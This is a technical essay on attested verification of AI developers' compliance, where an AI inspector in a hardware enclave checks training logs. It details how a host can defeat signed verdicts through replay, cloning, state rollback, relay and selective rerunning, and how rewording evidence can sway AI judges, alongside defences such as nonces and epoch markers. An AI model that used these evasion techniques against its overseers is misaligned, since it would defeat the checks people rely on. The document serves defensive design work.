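# Rollback, replay and selective rerunning of attested verification jobs

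## What an attested verdict proves and what it leaves open

Attested verification lets one party check another party's private data without seeing it. A program reads the data inside protected hardware and returns a verdict, and the hardware signs a statement of which program ran. The method comes from confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it. Cloud companies already sell this protection to customers who do not want their provider to read their files. AI governance researchers have taken up a harder use, in which a regulator or a foreign government could check how an AI developer trains its models without moving the models or the training data. In some designs, the checking program is itself an AI model.

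The signature proves which program ran, but much less about when it ran, how many times, and from what saved data it started. The party under inspection often controls all three because it owns the machine. It may be able to present an old verdict, rerun the program until it gets a favourable one, or restore the program to an earlier state.

### A developer and its treaty partner

Suppose a treaty limits how much computation a developer may use to train AI models in a year. The developer's treaty partner, in another country, wants to know whether the developer has kept to the limit, but the developer will not send its training logs abroad because they would reveal its methods. The two agree instead to use an *inspector*, an AI model with some surrounding code that reads the logs and returns a single bit, "kept" or "exceeded". Each execution of the inspector on a given set of logs is a *verification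 job*. Because the limit covers a whole year, the inspector carries a running total from one job to the next.

The inspector runs in the developer's own data centre, so the developer is the *host*, the party that operates the machine and can start, stop, copy or restore whatever runs on it. The partner is the *verifying party*, which relies on the verdict but has no control over the machine.

States might want such an arrangement because it could help them check each other's compliance without exposing secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, and that verification has historically been politically acceptable only if it avoided leaking secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford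 Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because states believe that the openness needed to demonstrate their compliance also makes them less safe. Confidential computing could ease this tradeoff. It gives the developer grounds to think that nobody will steal its logs and the partner grounds to think that the agreed test ran, and a one-bit answer leaves little room for other information to leak.

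Baker and colleagues also give a reason for using an AI inspector. A fixed script can only run the tests its authors foresaw. A human inspector can follow up a suspicion, but leaves knowing the developer's secrets. An AI agent could devise new tests as it goes and have its memory wiped afterwards, though in 2025 they thought it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. But if someone can wipe the agent's memory, someone can also reset it, and in the treaty example that may be the developer.

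One way to avoid this is to take the machine out of the developer's control. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, so that no single party would have all of a host's powers. It would take time and money to set up, and the secrets would have to be sent there in encrypted form. With an inspector on the developer's premises, the secrets don't have to leave, but the developer still controls the machine.

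### From loaded code to signed report

The inspector runs in an *enclave*, a hardware-protected area that the host cannot read or alter while it runs (often called a trusted execution environment, or TEE). *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) distinguishes enclaves that protect a single process, as Intel's older SGX does, from those that protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do. The virtual machine kind suits AI software better because developers don't have to rewrite it. In both kinds, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory before the contents leave the chip, so an operator who looks at that memory sees ciphertext.

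Before anything runs, the parties need to agree on the program. Someone packs the inspector's code and software libraries into one file, the enclave image. The design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a reproducible build as one way to gain confidence in this file. In a reproducible build, each party compiles the same source code and checks that the resulting files are identical. The treaty partner then knows which file the developer should load and can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

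When the developer loads the image, the hardware itself computes this hash, together with hashes of the lower layers of software, and keeps the result, called the *measurement*, where the host cannot edit it. The measurement protects only what it covers, so a feature flag or an environment variable outside the hash can change what a program does without changing the measurement. Gloria Z points to a review of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. If the treaty's compute limit were in such a variable, the developer could raise the limit and the partner would see nothing unusual.

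Each chip holds a secret key from the factory, and a chain of certificates connects the chip's signing key to the manufacturer. Code inside the enclave can request an *attestation report*, a statement signed by the hardware that contains the measurement and a few bytes chosen by the code. Those bytes can record what the inspector did. Without them, the report would show only that the inspector had been present on the machine.

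The logs may run to gigabytes and the free space is small, so the inspector's code puts a hash there. The hash should also cover the AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, since these usually arrive separately and so escape the measurement. (In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design the image is a general-purpose loader with no secrets in it, and the same image can serve many models.) Write *w* for the weights, *x* for the training logs, *v* for the one-bit verdict, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The code computes

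$$d = H\big(H(w)\,\|\,H(x)\,\|\,v\big)$$

and the hardware signs *d* together with the measurement *m*. The developer sends the partner the signed report, the verdict, and the two inner hashes H(*w*) and H(*x*). The partner then checks four things:

1. the certificates lead back to the manufacturer;
2. the signature matches *m* and *d*;
3. *m* is the measurement of the agreed image, and H(*w*) the hash of the agreed model;
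4. hashing H(*w*), H(*x*) and *v* gives *d*.

At no point does the partner see the logs.

Commercial products do not yet offer this last step ready-made. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found no vendor selling a certificate that ties each output to its input, the model weights and the enclave's configuration. It concluded that the idea still needs research and development, though academic systems have defined the basic operation.

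An enclave's memory is lost when the enclave stops, and the host controls the disk. The inspector therefore encrypts the running total under a key that the hardware releases only to the same code, usually on the same chip, and gives the ciphertext, called *sealed state*, to the developer to store. After a restart, the inspector obtains the key again, decrypts the total and continues from it. The developer cannot read the total without the key and cannot change it, because decryption fails if even one bit of the ciphertext is different.

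But the developer can keep every version. A file sealed in January still opens in June, and nothing in the encryption marks it as out of date. Sealing therefore keeps the state secret and intact but does not provide *state continuity*, the property that an enclave always resumes from its latest state.

### What the signature settles

If the four checks succeed, the partner knows that genuine hardware ran the agreed code with the agreed model, and that this code returned this verdict when given logs with a particular hash. The developer therefore cannot substitute a more lenient inspector, change the verdict from "exceeded" to "kept" before it reaches the partner, or later claim that the inspector read different logs.

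The signature does not show that the logs are true or that the inspector judged them correctly. Baker and colleagues treat the accuracy of a developer's declarations and their compliance with the rules as separate things to verify. False logs and wrong judgments are both serious problems, but we assume here that other measures keep the logs accurate and that the inspector is usually right.

Suppose also that the chip isolates the enclave as its maker intends, and that nobody has stolen or misused a signing key. This is a generous assumption. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports for any program without owning the chip. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies, as well as Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in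 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) rates enclave-based checks as probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, which a developer has in its own data centre. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the problems that would remain if engineers repaired all of these flaws.

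Those problems come from the powers that any host has. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls every machine and network outside the enclave. They add that even a cloud provider whose staff cannot look inside a virtual machine normally keeps a control plane, a set of administration tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services. In their reference design, the enclave can communicate with the outside only through the host. Stored files reach the inspector that way, and so would a message giving today's date. A valid report therefore leaves four matters open.

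**An attested verdict does not by itself prove that the run was recent.** *Replay* means presenting an old, genuine report or verdict as new. For example, the developer could send the partner a "kept" verdict in June that the inspector returned in March. The partner wants *freshness*, assurance that a report was produced after a known moment, and usually gets it with a challenge, an unpredictable number that must appear in the report.

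An attested verdict leaves open whether it came from the only run. The job could also have run in a *clone*, a second enclave with the same code, and possibly the same saved state, running beside the first. Gloria Z points out that the software that manages a machine's virtual machines could start a clone, and that the isolation between the two enclaves would keep each from learning anything about the other. Suppose the annual limit is 100 units, the total stands at 60, and the developer has declared two further training runs of 30 units each. A single enclave that read both logs would reach 120, which is over the limit. If two clones each start from 60 and read one log, both will stop at 90 and return "kept".

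An attested verdict does not prove that the enclave started from its latest state. *Rollback* means restarting an enclave from an older copy of its saved state. Suppose the total is 95, and the developer restores the file saved when the total was 60, then submits a new log of 20 units. The inspector computes a total of 80 and returns "kept", although the true total is 115.

**An attested verdict does not prove that the developer has disclosed every run.** *Selective rerunning* means running a job several times and disclosing only the favourable results. An AI model's output is usually partly random, so the inspector's verdict on a borderline log may vary between runs. A developer could run the inspector ten times and send the partner only the one report that came out "kept". The partner would then lack *completeness*, the assurance that every run has been disclosed.

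In practice, a developer might combine these moves, for instance by rolling the inspector back before each rerun so that every attempt starts from the same total. The reports are genuine in every case, so a partner who repeats the four checks more carefully will learn nothing new.

### Designs that already exist

This matters in practice because several groups intend to build such jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that developers could soon prove facts about their training by sharing workload logs with auditors. The auditors would at first check the logs by hand, and later versions might automate the check to keep the model's details private. This is very close to the treaty example. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to AI systems that help assess grant applications. *Hardware-Level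 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges today's enclaves better suited to bounded tasks on a single AI chip than to attesting an entire frontier training run. That favours a modest job such as reading logs, if the inspector fits on one chip.

The most fully specified protocol comes from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. Their setting has a company with a secret model, an auditor with secret test questions, and a cloud machine that neither of them trusts. The audit goes as follows:

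1. The enclave starts from a public image, generates a new pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation report containing the public key.
2. The company and the auditor each check the report. The company then encrypts its model to that key, and the auditor encrypts its test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test against the model inside a further layer of isolation, and arrives at one overall result.
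4. A second report binds the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The enclave publishes this report in a *transparency log*, a public append-only record whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed, and shuts down.

An enclave that later serves the model to the public can fetch the log entry, confirm that it has loaded the same model, and attach the audit result to each answer. The prototype ran standard safety and performance benchmarks on a small Llama model in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves had no access to a GPU, and the work cost about 22 times as much as it would have on one.

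Schnabl and colleagues recognize the host's powers in their threat model, which includes an adversary capable of "RAM snapshots, VM rollbacks, and side-channel attacks". They also say that the published protocols omit replay prevention, which a real implementation would need. According to the main text, the second report covers the result, but the pseudocode in the appendix passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing step and publishes the result beside them. This smaller gap is probably a slip, but anyone who built the system exactly as listed would get a signature that covers which test was run but not the score.

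The design makes reruns somewhat harder. Every start produces new keys, so the next enclave can't decrypt the auditor's questions, and a host who wanted another attempt would have to ask the auditor to encrypt them again. The host could avoid this if it could restore a snapshot of the running machine with the private key in its memory. In the treaty example, new keys are no obstacle because the developer supplies the logs itself and can encrypt them as often as it likes. If the enclave's messages pass through the host, the host can also stop a result it dislikes from reaching the transparency log.

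An open-source prototype from 2026, the auditor-in-a-box, is closer to the treaty example in another way, because a language model does the judging. The two parties first write a plan that lists every step in order. Each step is either ordinary code or an instruction to a named open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Some steps check that a question falls within the agreed scope, others answer it using the data, and the last ones filter the answer. Both parties sign the plan and send their encrypted data to the enclave, which releases only what the plan allows. In the worked example, an AI company learns what share of a user's conversations concerned work, and nothing more about them.

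Since the final filter can be ordinary code, it can cut the answer down to one bit whatever the language model does. But that limit applies to each run, so ten runs can release ten bits, and a developer with secrets to protect has its own reason to care how many runs take place. For monitoring over long periods, the enclave seals its decryption key to its own code and chip. Any fresh start of the same image on that chip can recover the key and open the stored data again.

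The software runs end to end in a real confidential virtual machine, but it is a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties, and a restart may lose the plans and the data. An append-only ledger records signatures, verdicts and appeals. The threat model assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and that either party may practise attacks on a private copy of the model for as long as it likes. It rules out reading the other party's data, changing the signed plan unilaterally and altering the code. It does not address what happens if the operator restarts the virtual machine, runs a second one or restores an earlier copy.

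## Replayed reports and the challenge that proves freshness

Replay takes less skill than the host's other moves. If the inspector returned "kept" in March and the developer went over the limit in April, the developer can resend the March report when the partner asks for a verdict in June. The report still passes all four checks, and the partner cannot tell from the hash of the logs that the logs are old.

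*PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting client software, faces the same difficulty, because the protected program can reach the attestation service only through software that an attacker may control. To prevent replay, it requires the verifier to accept a report only if the other side generated it in response to the current request, a requirement that would also suit the treaty.

### The exchange, message by message

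The usual way to meet this requirement is a challenge, or *nonce*. In the treaty example, the exchange has five steps:

1. The partner draws a random number *n*, notes the time and sends *n* to the developer.
2. The developer passes *n* to the enclave.
3. The inspector reads the logs *x*, reaches its verdict *v* and computes a new version of the hash *d* from the previous section, this time with *n* in it. The hardware signs *d* together with the measurement.
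4. The developer sends back the signed report, the verdict and the hashes of the model and the logs.
5. The partner computes *d* again from its own copy of *n*, compares the result with the signed value, and makes the other checks as before. It then strikes *n* off its list, so that no later report can use it.

The hash in step 3 is

$$d = H\big(n\,\|\,H(w)\,\|\,H(x)\,\|\,v\big)$$

where *w* stands for the model's weights. The March report fails in step 5 because it contains a different number or none. The developer cannot insert the new number afterwards, since that would change *d*, and only code running in the enclave can get the hardware to sign a new *d* under the inspector's measurement.

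The number must be unpredictable. If the partner used the date as its challenge, the developer could run the inspector in March with June's date and save the report until June. With a random 64-bit number, the developer would have to guess, and each guess would require a full run of the inspector. A million reports, each made with a different guess, would have about one chance in 18 trillion of including the right number.

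The partner therefore learns the interval in which the hardware signed the report. If the partner sent *n* at nine in the morning and the report arrived at three in the afternoon, the hardware signed it at some point in those six hours.

The interval applies to the signature, though, and the judgement behind the signature could be older. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, warns of this in its general architecture for attestation, known as RFC 9334. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives the example of a device that saves some values when it starts up and signs them only later, once it has a network connection and a nonce. An inspector could do the same by reaching a verdict in March, storing it, and asking for a signature when June's number arrived. The architecture's remedy is to add the age of the value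 to the time the exchange took:

$$(t_{\text{checked}} - t_{\text{sent}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{judged}}) < \text{limit}$$

The partner measures the first difference on its own clock, and the enclave reports the second. Six hours plus ninety days would exceed a one-day limit. But this check works only if the partner trusts the enclave to measure the ninety days correctly.

It seems simpler to put the rule in the inspector's code. The agreed program can wait for *n* before opening the logs, and the partner can confirm from the measurement that this program ran. That makes the whole judgement recent, but the developer could still give the inspector old logs. To catch this, the partner could send today's date with *n* and have the inspector compare that date with the last log entry. If the hash also includes the date, the developer can't alter it on the way.

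### Clocks, nonces and epoch markers

RFC 9334 describes two sources of freshness besides nonces. They differ in whose clock must be right and in how many people have reason to believe the result.

A *timestamp* needs a trustworthy clock on the enclave's side, roughly synchronized with the partner's. The partner accepts the report if the difference between the report's time and its own is below some threshold, which must allow for disagreement between the two clocks. Anyone who trusts the clock can rely on the timestamp, including someone who reads the report years later. But many enclaves have access only to an untrusted clock outside the protected area. A developer who controlled that clock could set it forward in March and get a verdict dated June. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), which proposes a format for signed records of AI runs, describes the clocks on two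 common platforms. Amazon's Nitro enclaves take their time from the host. Intel's TDX machines can read a counter in the processor, but changes in the processor's frequency can affect it.

With a nonce, the enclave needs no clock because the partner keeps time. The nonce adds a round of messages, and the partner must remember each one it draws until the answer comes. A more serious limitation is that a nonce proves freshness only to the party that drew it.

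An *epoch marker*, which RFC 9334 calls an epoch ID, comes from a third party, the distributor. For example, the distributor might send a new marker to enclaves and verifying parties every hour. The inspector puts the latest marker in its report, and the partner checks that this marker matches the latest one the partner has received. In practice the partner should accept the last few markers, since messages take time to arrive. Only the distributor needs a clock, and one marker serves any number of enclaves and verifying parties. Anyone who received the marker and trusts the distributor can use it to check that the report is fresh.

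According to the architecture, an attacker may forge, drop, delay or reorder epoch markers. In the treaty example, the developer can withhold June's markers from its own enclave, but the inspector's reports then contain an old marker and the partner rejects them. The danger is that June's markers reach the partner late, because it may then accept a report from a past epoch as fresh. Signing the markers prevents forgery, and a suitable connection reveals gaps and reordering, but the IETF concedes that neither prevents delay. The partner should therefore receive its markers over links that don't involve the developer.

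These methods can also be combined. If the enclave has a tamper-proof clock that nobody has set, a single challenge can establish how far it differs from the partner's clock, and after that, timestamps are enough. This would suit an inspector that reports every hour, provided the clock really is tamper-proof.

### Why the checking party must supply the number

Tsyrulnikov's draft (current version July 2026) turns these considerations into rules. It is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard. Each receipt covers a single request to an AI model and contains hashes of the model, the input and the output. The enclave signs the receipt with a key it holds. Such a receipt is close to what the treaty's inspector has to produce.

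In this format a nonce is optional. If there is one, it must have at least 64 bits of randomness, and the party checking freshness must supply it. A number that the enclave generates itself gives no protection against replay. In the treaty example, if the inspector had drawn its own number in March, the March report would contain a random number, but the partner would have nothing to compare it with in June.

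A checker that sends no nonce can use two weaker tests. It can reject receipts whose timestamp is older than some maximum age, and it can keep a list of receipt identifiers and reject duplicates. Tsyrulnikov calls the result "recentness, not freshness", and warns that compromised software in the enclave could sign receipts ahead of time.

The draft requires either a nonce or duplicate detection before anyone claims that a receipt came from a genuine enclave. I think only the nonce is good enough for the treaty partner, because the host is the suspect. Detecting duplicates with a list of identifiers catches a receipt that the developer presents twice, but not one that the developer obtained in March and has never shown to anybody. The maximum age should catch that receipt, but it may not on platforms where the developer sets the clock.

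A nonce demonstrates freshness only to the party that issued it, as Tsyrulnikov puts it, so even a proper nonce is of little use to people who come later. Suppose an international court examines the June report two years afterwards. The court can see *n* in the records, but it did not see the partner draw it, so it cannot rule out that the partner and the developer agreed on the number in March. It may believe the partner's own record of when it sent *n*, but then its confidence rests on the partner and no longer on the hardware. An auditor who neither issued nor observed the nonce needs outside evidence, such as a transparency log that adds its own timestamp to each receipt.

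### A report at boot and a verdict hours later

So far the hardware has signed after the inspector reached its verdict. Many real systems instead request the attestation report when the enclave starts and rely on it for as long as the enclave runs. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, call this the attestation gap. A program that passes the check at boot may later load unauthorized code or begin to leak data, and the boot report will look the same. They propose gathering evidence at regular intervals while the program runs.

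Verdicts raise a further problem, even if nobody tampers with the program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* is a useful example because its design resembles the treaty job. At launch, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement, a nonce and a timestamp. The report also certifies a signing key that the enclave generates for the session. For each grant application, the enclave uses this key to sign a bundle containing the hashes of the input and output and a timestamp from an outside authority. The hardware's signature therefore authenticates the result only indirectly, through the key.

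In such a chain, the nonce dates only the launch. If the developer started the inspector on 1 March and left it running, the session key would still be valid in June, and so would a "kept" verdict signed with it on 2 March. The outside timestamp helps because it doesn't come from the developer's clock. But a timestamping authority normally certifies only that data existed by a certain time, so the inspector could have reached its verdict well before then.

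The partner might try to close the gap by asking for a second hardware report in June with a fresh number in it. That would show the inspector is running in June, but would not connect the June number with the verdict. The developer could send the new report together with the old "kept", and both would be genuine. To prevent this kind of mixing, everything that belongs together has to go into one hash:

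$$d = H\big(n\,\|\,k\,\|\,H(w)\,\|\,H(x)\,\|\,v\big)$$

Here *k* is the public half of the enclave's signing key. The same signature covers *n* and *v*, so the developer cannot pair today's number with an older verdict. It also covers *k*, so the partner can check that any later message signed with the matching private key comes from the same enclave.

If the code simply joined the values together, "ab" followed by "c" would give the same string as "a" followed by "bc", and a report about one set of values could pass as a report about another. To prevent this, Tsyrulnikov's construction for Intel's TDX puts the length before each variable-length field. It also begins with a label that names the protocol, so that nobody can reuse a hash from another system. The final hash is 64 bytes long, which is exactly the space that TDX leaves free in a report.

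That construction covers the signing key and the nonce but not the verdict, which the key signs separately in the receipt. The draft therefore requires the checker to confirm that any nonce in the receipt matches the one in the hardware report. Tsyrulnikov's own implementation enforces the full chain only on Amazon's Nitro. On Intel's platform, its receipts still refer to a report made at boot, and a separate document ties the signing key to the hardware. Under the draft's rules, such a receipt counts as a signed log entry and does not prove that the run took place in an enclave.

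Hashing *n* along with the verdict has a small additional benefit, which is that it can hide the verdict from outsiders. A one-bit verdict has only two possible values, so an outsider who knows the other inputs can hash both and see which one matches. Tsyrulnikov suggests mixing in a secret value to prevent this, and the nonce can be that value as long as outsiders never see it.

### Passing the challenge to another machine

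A host that can't answer a challenge with an old report may be able to have another machine answer it. In a *relay*, the host forwards the challenge to a different enclave that runs the right code on genuine hardware, then returns that enclave's report as if it came from the machine the partner asked about.

Suppose the developer has two data centres, each with its own inspector. The first has a running total of 95 units against a limit of 100, and the second has a total of 10. The partner addresses its challenge to the first inspector, but the developer gives it to the second, along with a log of 20 units. The second inspector correctly computes 30 and returns "kept". The report contains the right number and the right measurement, but it comes from the wrong machine.

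Most research on this problem concerns attested TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, and in attested TLS the server also sends an attestation report so that the client knows it is talking to an enclave. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have examined these protocols with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* that a leading draft broke server authentication, the part of TLS that confirms to a client which server it has reached. In a talk the following month, Sardar (2025) added that when the enclave produces its report before the connection begins, the client has no assurance that the report is fresh for its own session.

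*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the flaw to the use of attestation evidence in place of the certificate that normally names a TLS server. Both Intel's protocol and an IETF proposal make this substitution. The IETF proposal improved on Intel's by making the evidence fresh, but neither checks the server's identity, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave. One compromised enclave anywhere in the world could therefore undermine every connection of this type.

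Diversion sends the client to the wrong genuine server. Relay is worse for secrecy because the attacker stays between the client and the enclave, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes. The attacker opens its own connection to the genuine enclave, takes the session information from the enclave's report, and reuses it in a connection with the client, so it can read the traffic on both connections.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examine seven choices of bytes to include in the report when a protocol attests during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Two are nonces from the client. The others are the server's public key, a value derived early from the connection's keys, and three combinations. None of the seven prevented relay in a model where the attacker may learn the enclave's temporary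 connection key. The researchers argue that the report must depend on a secret that only the two ends of the connection share, and recommend attesting after the handshake, once such a secret exists.

One of the flaws received an official vulnerability number and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In July 2026 an industry consortium responded to the findings by archiving its vulnerable implementation, and the affected IETF proposal was withdrawn by its authors.

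The risk depends on how an attacker could obtain the connection key. *TEE Anchor* assumes that this takes a physical attack, at least in designs that bind more than a nonce, and proposes a proof that the machine belongs to an organization where such attacks are infeasible. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues think the key could also leak in other ways. For example, if somebody clones an enclave or rolls back its random number generator, the enclave may generate an earlier key again. This disagreement hardly matters for the treaty, because the developer has physical access and can also attempt cloning and rollback. Proving that the machine belongs to the developer doesn't help, since the developer is the party under inspection.

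However, the treaty job is less exposed than a web connection. If the partner sends nothing secret and one signed report contains the logs' hash, the verdict and the challenge, a relay gives the developer nothing to eavesdrop on. The report is still a true statement about the logs with that hash. The partner also needs to know which machine answered, because the running total differs between machines. It could register the machines at the start of the treaty and accept reports only from those. On Nitro, Tsyrulnikov's format has an optional field that identifies the particular instance. If the partner wanted to send secrets, such as hidden test questions, it would have to encrypt them to a key that appears in the enclave's own report, and the findings on attested TLS would apply in full.

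### A treaty with many members

If the treaty has twenty members and only one sends a challenge, the other nineteen are in the same position as the court, because they did not see that member draw its number. The member may be an ally of the developer and may have given it the number months in advance.

Each member could send its own challenge and ask for its own report. With a job that takes hours, this means either twenty runs or one run followed by twenty signatures, and in the second case the members have to trust the code not to sign old verdicts. It is cheaper to combine the challenges. The developer collects all twenty numbers, and the inspector puts their joint hash in the report:

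$$N = H\big(n_1\,\|\,n_2\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,n_{20}\big)$$

Each member receives the full list, checks that its own number is included and recomputes *N*. The member then knows that the hardware signed the report after that number was drawn, regardless of what the other members did. One slow or obstructive member could delay the process, so the treaty would need a deadline after which the inspector proceeds without that member. An auditor, or a state that joins the following year, contributed no number, so this check gives them no assurance that the report was fresh.

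Epoch markers suit a large or changing membership better. *Epoch Markers*, an IETF draft (Fossati, Pan and colleagues, 2026), compares them to ticks of a clock and calls the system that produces them the Epoch Bell. All recipients of a marker share the new epoch without consulting their own clocks. The treaty organization could run the bell and publish a signed marker every hour. Members would then have to trust whoever runs it not to give the developer a marker early, since a developer who had June's marker in March could prepare June's report then.

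A marker in a report shows the earliest time the hardware could have signed it. Someone checking the report later also needs to know the latest possible signing time, which a transparency log can provide. If a report contains the marker published at 14:00 and the log recorded the report at 15:20, the hardware signed it within those eighty minutes. Anyone who trusts the source of the markers and the log can verify this years later. In Tsyrulnikov's analysis, a log entry alone does not establish when the run took place, and no log can reveal a receipt that its owner never submitted.

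### Ten runs on one challenge

The same limitation applies to the challenge, and a developer can exploit it without breaking any of the rules above. Suppose the true total is close to the limit, the inspector's verdict varies from run to run, and each run takes two hours. On Monday at 09:00 the partner sends one number *n* and asks for an answer within 24 hours, to allow for delays.

The developer starts ten enclaves from the agreed image and gives each one *n* and the same logs. By 11:00 it has ten verdicts, seven "exceeded" and three "kept". The hardware has signed all ten reports, and each contains *n*, the right measurement and the right hashes. The developer sends the partner one of the "kept" reports and deletes the other nine.

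The partner recomputes *d* and it matches. It then finds *n* on its list, confirms that no other report has used it, and strikes it off. The report passes because, in the IETF's account, a matching nonce shows that the signature came after the nonce was generated. That is true of all ten reports, so the challenge limits how early a report can be signed but not how many there are.

A tighter deadline would help only partly. With *k* machines, a deadline of *T* hours and a job that takes *t* hours, the developer can complete

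$$k \times \lfloor T/t \rfloor$$

runs on a single challenge, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten machines and 24 hours allow 120 runs. If the partner cuts the deadline to two and a half hours, the developer can no longer run the job several times in a row on one machine, but it still gets ten attempts, and it can get more by adding machines. Nor would it help by itself to withhold *n* until the developer has committed to a particular set of logs, since all ten runs can use those logs.

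Having the inspector refuse a number it has already used does not work, because clones cannot share records of used numbers. Writing the number into the sealed state does not help either when the developer decides which version of that state the next enclave receives.

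## Running the inspector many times and showing the best verdict

A developer can run ten inspectors on one challenge and submit a single favourable report without breaking any cryptography. Because the inspector sometimes makes mistakes, each extra run is another chance of a mistake in the developer's favour.

### The chance of at least one pass

Suppose the developer has exceeded the treaty's limit. Let *q* be the probability that a single run nevertheless returns "kept", which counts as a pass. If the runs are independent, all *k* of them return "exceeded" with probability (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the developer gets at least one pass with probability

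$$P_k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

An inspector with *q* = 0.10 catches nine violations out of ten when it runs once. A developer who runs it ten times on a violation has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass, and 29 runs raise that chance to 95%.

The developer needs more runs if the inspector is more accurate. With *q* = 0.01, it would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of at least one favorable verdict. But if each run takes two hours, ten machines can complete 120 runs in a day, which gives it a 70% chance.

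When *kq* is well below 1, the formula is close to *kq*. Ten hidden runs are then about as harmful as making the inspector ten times more likely to miss a violation.

### What one disclosed pass is worth

The partner sees only the pass and has to decide how strongly it indicates compliance. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability that a compliant developer would produce this evidence divided by the probability that a violating one would. The partner multiplies its earlier odds of compliance by this ratio to get its new odds.

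Suppose a compliant developer passes 95% of single runs and a violating one passes 10%. If the partner knows that only one run took place, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. A partner who began with even odds would then be about 90% confident that the developer had kept to the limit.

Now suppose that either kind of developer could have made *k* runs in secret and shown the best. The ratio becomes

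$$LR_k = \frac{1-0.05^k}{1-0.90^k}$$

| Possible runs | Violator's chance of a pass | Likelihood ratio of one disclosed pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 29 | 95% | 1.05 |

At ten runs, the partner who began with even odds would be only 61% confident. This changes little if compliant developers always stop after one run, because the ratio at ten is then 0.95/0.65, which is still about 1.5.

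The partner will rarely know *k*, and suspicion of hidden runs is enough to make a pass weaker evidence. If the partner thinks there is a one in five chance that a violator would make ten hidden runs, and otherwise expects a single run, the violator's chance of a pass is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.21. The ratio falls from 9.5 to about 4.5. This also hurts an honest developer, because it cannot show that it ran the job only once.

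An "exceeded" verdict is affected differently. A compliant developer would fail ten independent runs in a row about once in ten trillion attempts, while a violator would do so 35% of the time. A developer that could rerun freely and still has no pass to show therefore looks very guilty. With hidden reruns, the test can still incriminate a developer but can hardly clear one. (This relies heavily on the runs being independent, which they probably aren't.)

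The partner could demand several passing reports instead of one, but a violator could still get them by running the inspector more times. With *q* = 0.10, three passing reports would take 30 runs on average, instead of ten for one.

### Why a deadline does not solve this

A tight deadline stops repeat runs on one machine but not copies running in parallel, as with the ten enclaves sharing one challenge. The partner also can't set the deadline below the length of a single run, because a compliant developer would miss it too.

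Running the inspector 29 times, at two hours per run, takes the developer 58 machine-hours. A company that trains models large enough to need a treaty limit can easily spare that.

The partner would do better to limit the number of machines whose reports it accepts. Suppose it has registered four machines, each with room for one inspector, and the deadline leaves time for only one run on each. A violator then has a 34% chance of getting a pass, and a disclosed pass has a likelihood ratio of just under 3, which is an improvement on an unlimited *k*. A machine with room for several enclaves would count as several machines.

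### Where the variation comes from

All of this requires the inspector to give different verdicts on the same evidence. A conventional program that adds up log entries normally would not, but an AI inspector may, for several reasons.

The most obvious source of variation is *sampling*. A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random from the likely continuations. A different early choice can lead to a different argument and so to a different verdict. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, but some variation usually remains, for example because the hardware may round its arithmetic differently from run to run.

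Tools can also cause runs to differ. An inspector that works as an agent may search the logs, run scripts and open files. A search may time out on a busy machine, or return only the first fifty matches in whatever order the disk supplies them, so the inspector may reason from different material in each run. The developer operates the machine and may be able to cause some of these differences deliberately.

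Finally, the developer prepares the evidence, so it may have some choice over the order and wording. Five log files can go to the inspector in 120 different orders. The developer also writes the job names and comments in the logs, and "evaluation sweep" may sound less like training than "run 7, continued".

Research on AI judges suggests that such details matter. In these studies, a language model usually compares two answers to a question and picks the better one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models the same judging instructions in two wordings. In 5 of 20 cases, the majority verdict over 20 trials changed with the wording. The treaty partner would fix the instructions in advance, but the wording of the evidence could plausibly have a similar effect.

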